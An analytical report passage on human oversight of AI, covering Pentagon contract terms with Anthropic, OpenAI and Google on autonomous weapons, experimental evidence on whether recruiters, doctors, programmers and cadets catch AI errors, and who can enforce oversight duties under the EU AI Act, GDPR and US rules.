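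Anthropic's argument on weapons was partly about reliability. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the company said autonomous weapons need "proper oversight" and "guardrails" that do not yet exist. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen failures in its model that a commander has not. A promise to act lawfully also offers limited protection when the customer writes many of the rules, since the Pentagon can revise its weapons directive without asking Congress.

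The first argument for the government's position is that elected officials and the commanders under them answer to the public for military operations, while a software company does not. A contract that let the company decide which lawful missions could go ahead would move a public decision into private hands. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning, and its principles say that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors".

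The case is also practical, because a unit that plans its operations around one model can't easily replace it halfway through. Suppose the contract banned autonomous weapons and the parties disagreed about whether a ship's missile defences counted. The company could end the dispute by withdrawing the model, and the ship's crew would bear the consequences. The danger was greater because Anthropic had until recently been the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has since said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor is a priority.

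These arguments justify refusing the contract terms, and perhaps buying from someone else. They are weaker as reasons for the designation, which treats the supplier itself as a security risk.

The courts have so far disagreed about that step. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

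The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every company that trains and updates a model can influence it. That includes the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". The Intercept (2026) warned that outsiders would not be able to check this claim. Built In points out that "responsibility" could mean accountability after force is used, whereas Anthropic's "oversight" suggests that people take part before or during the decision to use it.

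OpenAI announced a red line: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The prohibition in the contract language it published is narrower. The military may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but may not use it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Because of that condition, the clause may forbid very little. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require human control. A government lawyer could therefore argue that department policy never triggers the restriction. A judge might read "human control" more broadly, to mean whatever human role the directive requires, but even then the contract would only require the department to follow its own rules.

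OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. In the published passage on weapons, however, only the sentence about testing cites the January 2023 directive. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy", which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

The technical terms are probably firmer. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, so this prevents one kind of autonomous weapon, but a model could still rank targets before launch. OpenAI also runs its own filters and says cleared staff are "in the loop". The published terms don't require those staff to approve anything before the military acts on it, so they are not in the loop in the strict sense.

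On 2 March, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans. The addition covers personal data bought from commercial sources. The government therefore accepted a written limit from a supplier, but the limit begins with "Consistent with applicable laws".

OpenAI's national security principles, which its usage policy now incorporates, come close to the Pentagon's standard. At a conference in April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, attributed the phrase "appropriate human judgment" to the Pentagon, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). Under the principles, such judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other conditions of use. The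 principles do not categorically exclude targeting, which is hard to reconcile with the red line announced in February.

The commander who launches the radar-hunting drone would meet this standard, and the drone would still be within its limits if it attacked the radar beside the school.

The principles go beyond the directive in one respect. They acknowledge that reviewers may defer to a system, have too little time to assess its output or be unable to intervene, and they say that judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". Where those risks are significant, OpenAI "should" help governments design tools that make intervention and deactivation practical. Such a tool might allow someone to save the school, but the principles do not make providing one a condition of every deal.

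### Google's contract

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, despite a protest by more than 600 employees. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause uses the word "control", which Google had dropped from its principles a year earlier, and expressly includes target selection.

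The rest of the sentence weakens this considerably. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so ignoring it would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that appropriate oversight does not have to include a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Decoder, which reports both views, also quotes a provision that gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The final phrase of the sentence can also be read as applying to both uses, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with appropriate human oversight.

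Google says it is committed to a "consensus" against these uses without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Elsewhere, Google has limited its own work, which it could do without anyone's consent. Tom's Hardware reports that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

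| Company | Position on autonomous weapons | Who decides whether a use is allowed | Control it keeps over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the terms it sought | No use | The contract, even where the law is looser | The Pentagon refused the terms |
| OpenAI | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | Largely the department, through its own policy | Runs and updates its own filters; can end the contract if the department breaks it |
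| Google | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight and control | The government | Must help change its filters on request; no veto |

### Whose hand is on the switch?

NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" is able to block an AI system's use, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Next Web describes the rule as banning these actions without the government's prior approval.

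A vendor could meet a ban on unapproved changes more easily than a ban on the capability to make them. It can promise not to switch off a model, but it still has the capability if the model runs on its computers. OpenAI's agreement has this problem. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and will run and update the filters that enforce its red lines, and those filters prevent use when they block a request. If the Pentagon added the new clause to that agreement, OpenAI would have to give up some of this discretion or get approval to use it. Google's duty to adjust its filters on request fits the memorandum much better.

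Putting a supplier and an adversary in the same clause makes sense from a commander's position, though it may seem insulting. An air-defence crew whose software stops working is in the same danger whether a hacker or a conscientious engineer stopped it. The government also has good reason to control updates, because a new version of a model may behave differently from the one soldiers tested. But requiring approval can delay urgent corrections. If a developer discovers that its model mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, the approval process has to be fast enough to let the developer correct this the same day.

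Withdrawing a model is a poor way for a vendor to stop a particular strike. Nobody at the company would see the radar beside the school in time, and shutting down the model might leave the drone flying. Withdrawal is more useful against a pattern of misuse. If a company learned that officers were approving its model's suggested targets after ten seconds each, it could withhold the model until they took longer. Few other outsiders would know enough to object, and even fewer could act.

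NSPM-11 also makes it riskier for companies to object, because it directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms, but under the new clause the government might treat that as an attempt to prevent use.

The memorandum thus removes the vendor's ability to disable a weapon, but it does not assign that ability to any particular person, because its definition of "controllability" does not specify who must be able to act. The operator of a weapon that no company can disable might therefore also be unable to recall it.

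### The exchange of November 2026

The same companies publicly disagreed that autumn about handing even more control to AI. Axios (November 2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

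Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful because "humans in charge" can mean very different things. A passenger in a driverless car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination, and a legislature still writes the traffic laws. Altman's position is also compatible with this kind of delegation, since OpenAI's principles let a weapon act within limits that people have set.

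The distinction helps less with the cases in between. Assessing one loan application is a task, but a system that assesses every application in a country in effect sets policy on who gets credit. Selecting a radar to attack is also a task, but Anthropic went to court after refusing to let the military use Claude in autonomous weapons. Anthropic doesn't let its customers hand over even driving completely. Its usage policy lists steering a vehicle near people among the high-risk physical actions, so a qualified person must be able to watch the car and stop it at any time.

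## Can the people named in these documents actually intervene?

Most of the laws, directives and company policies above rely on people with the authority to correct an AI system to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Researchers have tested whether recruiters, doctors, programmers and army cadets do this. They corrected some errors, missed many others, and were often confident about work that was wrong.

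### What Green found in 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 documents from around the world and sorts them by what they emphasise. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern risk assessments used by American criminal courts and one county's child welfare service.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
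|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human step may be enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | Nobody defines it, and its usual elements are hard to achieve or do not help |

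Green found little evidence that decisions improve when reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice. The policies that ask for "meaningful" input, which look the most promising, suggest all three. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London who supervised a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

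Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

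Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the oversight before using either. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm crosses no ethical red line, that it is trustworthy, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If staff would work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Tests could start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move on to the agency's staff. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

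An agency that wants an algorithm would design the test itself, so it could choose easy errors. Staff who know that researchers are watching may also be more careful than usual. But an agency would find it harder to defend a failed test than a vague promise of oversight, and Green found no policy in 2021 that required such tests.

Green bases his view of what people can do on other researchers' experiments, nearly all of which predate today's language models. His article also cites contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This suggests that some reviewers can intervene effectively, which supports testing each arrangement separately.

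### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest such tests in the summer of 2023, on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose did well.

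About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The professionals had full authority to ignore the advice and knew what was wrong with it, so they had most of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires, yet the generic AI still changed whom they chose.

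However, they often didn't follow the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias.

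The payment scheme makes the result less conclusive. Most participants would have earned more by always following their AI, even the discriminatory one, so correcting discrimination could cost them money. But real recruiters face a similar conflict. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough and recommends that organisations monitor outcomes and show decision-makers data on their own performance.

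### Doctors who check an AI's answer

Before 2025, the most striking medical results came from studies that deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then got 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures show how far people can be misled but don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

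Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared, in a randomised trial, doctors who could consult error-free AI advice with doctors whose AI advice contained mistakes. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 points lower, although consulting the AI was voluntary. Because both groups had AI, the trial measured the harm of wrong advice, though the newsletter presents the result as the harm of using AI.

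*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives a more balanced picture because the AI system it tested made its own mistakes. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors got 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

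The 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong matter most for oversight. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, these doctors read the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, but that evidence came from the system they were checking.

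The AI alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, more than the doctors achieved with its help across the whole study. The two sets of questions are not identical, but other research has found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without one 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The evidence review in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

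If a system is right more often than its reviewer, each override is more likely to be a mistake unless the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. That is a good argument against telling reviewers to override more often, but a weaker one for removing them, because the system's average accuracy doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis is wrong.

### Programmers who check an agent's work

AI agents' work is harder to review, because the reviewer sees the finished product and may not have followed the steps. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

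Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

An obvious failure made participants more attentive, but only briefly. In two tasks, the checks failed openly and a comment pointed to the error. Participants caught a silent defect 12 out of 24 times when it came right after one of these tasks, but only 1 out of 11 times when a task with correct code came in between. Reviewers of a reliable agent will mostly see correct work, so they would normally be in the second situation.

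### Seven to ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Soldiers often have much less time than programmers. In a 2022 survey experiment, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz was later responsible for the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

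People changed their answers more often when the adviser seemed well tested. Those who knew a little about AI were the most susceptible to automation bias, more so than those who knew almost nothing or a lot. Short training courses could therefore leave staff with just enough knowledge to trust the system too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. In an analysis limited to wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2%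 for the public.

Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, sticking to a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This may partly reflect confidence in their own eyes rather than distrust of the machine. The cadets' result is encouraging for armed forces, but the study cannot show that military training caused it, and the cadets were tested at a desk rather than in combat.

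### When the veto existed and nobody used it

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile. The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, but the British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary says they had about a minute to decide. It says their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the battery lacked its usual links to headquarters. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook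 the plane for a ballistic missile.

The Tornado case meets many of the formal requirements in today's documents, since a trained person had authority over the missile launch. But the crew lacked a second source of information, and their training had prepared them to accept the system's output.

The facts are less clear in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

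Kahn and colleagues also think that the reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. There would still be a problem, but it would lie in the threshold commanders set. If the threshold were low, an analyst could examine a weak case for an hour, find that it meets the threshold and approve it. In either account, the army could truthfully say that a human approved each target.

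### Who takes the blame

After such failures, people often blame the operator, who was there and formally had the power to stop the system, even if its design left little chance of doing so. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in Elish's words as quoted in the EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight.

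Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the software. The police disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

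The detective was partly to blame, and Green accepts that the investigation could have been more thorough. A crumple zone exists when a person's blame far exceeds the power they had. An investigator should therefore ask what the reviewer could have known and done in the time available before asking why they didn't do it. Company policies that require customers to carry out human review make this harder because they give the vendor someone to blame in advance.

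### Mistakes that people make without AI

Comparing reviewers with a perfect standard would be unfair, because the dermatology doctors were wrong 29% of the time on their own, and the recruiters had preferences before any AI advised them.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but argues that people must still make lethal decisions in close combat because AI cannot judge intent and context. His story supports the first point better than the second, because human judgment failed.

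People can also override a machine that is right, so the power to override does not always prevent harm. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its identification with their own wrong judgment.

### When does review improve the outcome?

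Many documents define meaningful review by what the reviewer has, such as authority or training, but the EDPS report considers oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality. The report lists 12 common but flawed assumptions, including that operators know what to do, that they have the authority to decide, and that a human and a machine together work better than either alone. It recommends enough time for review, decent working conditions, training and relevant expertise. The experiments support some of these remedies more than others.

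Reviewers need enough time to find subtle faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the difference was time spent repairing the code, so the figures do not prove that five more minutes would have helped on the tasks where they missed it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, so difficult cases need more time than the average suggests.

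The number of cases that need review also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two agents whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one agent's tasks and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that chooses an agent for its accuracy alone could need about a third more reviewers.

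More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the radiologists showed the same pattern. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the programmers' results. Requiring reviewers to be able to do the job they are checking may therefore matter more than requiring "AI literacy".

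*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs. It recommends rotating reviewers, reserving time to practise the underlying work, and building deliberate pauses into the software. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot measure a loss of skill over years, so this danger could be larger than the results above suggest.

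Green cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The doctors in the dermatology study did this and still abandoned many correct answers when the AI's sources looked convincing. An independent source of information, such as a second sensor or the applicant's full file, probably helps more than a preliminary decision.

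Participants in the programming study caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Feedback does not always work. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of the algorithm. It also mentions child welfare experts in Britain who did correct wrong advice, and argues that the law should require tests of oversight.

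### Which wording matches the evidence

Some phrases in the documents correspond to these conditions, and others only sound as if they do.

| Wording | What it secures | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum workload per shift (the EDPS's checklist) | Time for each case | Probably necessary, but a person can still use the time badly |
| Analysis of the output together with other relevant information (California) | An independent view | Helps if the information does not come from the same system |
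| Independent review of the underlying record (the US personnel office's memo) | An independent view | The same, and it takes much more time |
| Competence and training (Article 26 of the AI Act) | Skill, if it means skill in the task | Good evidence for expertise, mixed evidence for AI training |
| Authority to change the decision (EU guidelines, California) | The power to intervene | Necessary, but Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals had it and the AI still swayed them |
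| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Knowledge of the danger | Weak, since the bias survives training and instructions to check |
| "Appropriate" or "suitable" oversight | Nothing specific | Nothing to test |

Of the conditions people need to intervene, drafters most often include authority, perhaps because it costs nothing to grant. They most often leave out time, which is expensive.

An organisation can test whether its own reviewers intervene. The hospital that sorts cases by urgency could deliberately miscategorise 40 old cases and mix them into the nurse's queue over a month, while making sure they don't affect any real patient's place. If the nurse corrects 16 of the 40, about the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects, the hospital knows that the nurse misses most of the errors. It could then reduce the caseload to 160 cases a shift and repeat the test to see whether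 the nurse corrects more.

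## Who can enforce these duties, and does vague wording defeat them?

An organisation that learns its reviewers miss most errors can carry on as before unless someone can make it change. Who has that power depends on the type of document, and under several types nobody outside the organisation has it.

| Document | Who can complain | Who can inspect | Heaviest consequence | Who can grant an exception |
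|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone, to a national authority | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Nobody, for a single company's oversight duty |
| GDPR | The person affected, to a data protection authority or a court | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of turnover, plus compensation | Legislators, who can authorise automated decisions |
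| OMB memorandum, 2025 | Nobody has a right to under the memorandum | The agency's chief AI officer, and OMB | The agency must stop using the system | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Directive 3000.09 | Nobody outside the department | The department; Congress can ask questions | Officials refuse to approve the weapon | The deputy secretary |
| Company policies | The company and its customer; regulators, if a public claim is false | The company, as far as it can see the use | Loss of access, or a regulator's order | The company |
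| UN expert group's report, OECD principles, strategies | Nobody | Nobody | None | No exception needed |

### How an AI Act fine reaches Article 14

Article 99, in *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, lets authorities fine providers that break Article 16 and deployers that break Article 26. It does not list Article 14, which requires human oversight, but Article 16 obliges providers to make sure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A vendor that sells a CV-screening tool without a working override therefore breaks Article 14, and the authority can fine it for breaking Article 16. If an employer gives the oversight job to an untrained temp, the authority can fine the employer directly for breaking Article 26.

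The two-person check on biometric matches is less straightforward to enforce. If a stadium acts on a match that only one person has confirmed, the authority would probably have to show that the stadium ignored the provider's instructions, which Article 26 requires it to follow. But the evidence should be easy to find, because Article 12 requires these systems to log who verified each match.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger companies. A retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small vendor with a turnover of €40 million up to €1.2 million. This difference matters because the vendor writes the instructions that determine how much checking the chain must do.

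Authorities must also consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was negligent and what the offender gained from it. If the instructions require someone to read all 900 rejections and the chain reads only 90, the wages the chain saved are a gain that counts against it.

Under the EU AI Act, each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits office may pay nothing for a breach that a company could be fined for. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but the Act provides no compensation.

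The 2026 amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI body, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission can separately fine developers of general-purpose models under *Article 101* of the AI Act, but the duties behind those fines concern the models, not the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### What someone can claim under data protection law

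The GDPR does more for the person affected. Someone refused a loan by software can complain to a data protection authority without charge, or sue the lender. The authority can ban the processing, fine the lender or order it to provide human intervention.

The applicant can also claim compensation for financial or emotional harm. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a claimant must prove damage as well as a breach, although the damage need not be serious. Suppose the applicant with the out-of-date debt record borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate three percentage points higher. The extra cost is about €300 in the first year. To recover this from the lender for denying a human review, the applicant would have to show that a reviewer would probably have granted the loan. Few people would go to court over that amount, so enforcement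 depends largely on authorities and consumer groups.

Britain's regulator can impose fines on a similar scale. In California, individuals can sue under the privacy statute only over certain data breaches, so someone denied a proper appeal against an automated decision has to rely on the state's regulators.

### Waivers for federal agencies

The 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) binds federal agencies. When a commenter doubted that the office could make agencies stop using AI that breaks its rules, OMB (2024) cited two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. The 2025 memorandum is also based on these acts.

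OMB says in a footnote that the 2025 memorandum does not "create rights or obligations for the public". A person refused a housing loan therefore can't sue the agency for lacking "suitable" oversight. They may still be able to challenge the refusal itself, or the procedure behind it, under administrative law or the constitutional right to due process.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver requires a written risk assessment and a new certification every year. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to report waivers. These conditions are sensible, but the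 officer who grants the waivers must also promote AI in the agency.

Agencies have rarely used this power. Their deadline for putting the safeguards in place was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, though some did not respond (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. It waived the independent review of a document-search tool, which did not need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

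One likely reason is that reclassifying a system is easier. The Energy Department moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot from "high-impact" to "not high-impact", and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Both decisions may be right, since a records system is seldom used to make decisions about people. But reclassification removes every safeguard at once, and the agency does not have to renew it each year.

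The duty to stop had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, and the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. But the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

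### Waivers for weapons

The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 lets any of four senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The one-sentence provision requires no written risk assessment, expiry date or public summary. On paper, it is harder to exempt a document-search tool from independent review than an autonomous weapon from senior review.

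The waiver covers only the review. The armed services must still design the weapon to allow appropriate human judgment, train its operators and have lawyers examine it. But the three officials who would otherwise verify the design no longer have to, so the service that wants the weapon judges its own work.

In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon met the conditions for review or that any that did had a waiver.

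Congress is the remaining body that could enforce these duties. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, and senators can write letters, as Gallego did. The 2026 defence bill would also make the department report incidents and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the bill's provision on human authority over lethal force. American courts rarely rule on how the military fights, so Congress would have to enforce that provision through hearings and budgets.

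### Contracts and public claims

A company's usage policy binds the customers who accept it. If a retail chain lets Claude reject applicants without the review Anthropic requires, Anthropic can cut off the chain's access. The rejected applicants normally can't enforce the policy, because they are not parties to the contract.

With government customers, the pressure can run the other way, since a company that resists NSPM-11 can lose its contracts. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum provides for termination "for default or for convenience". Termination for default is harsher because it treats the supplier as having failed to perform.

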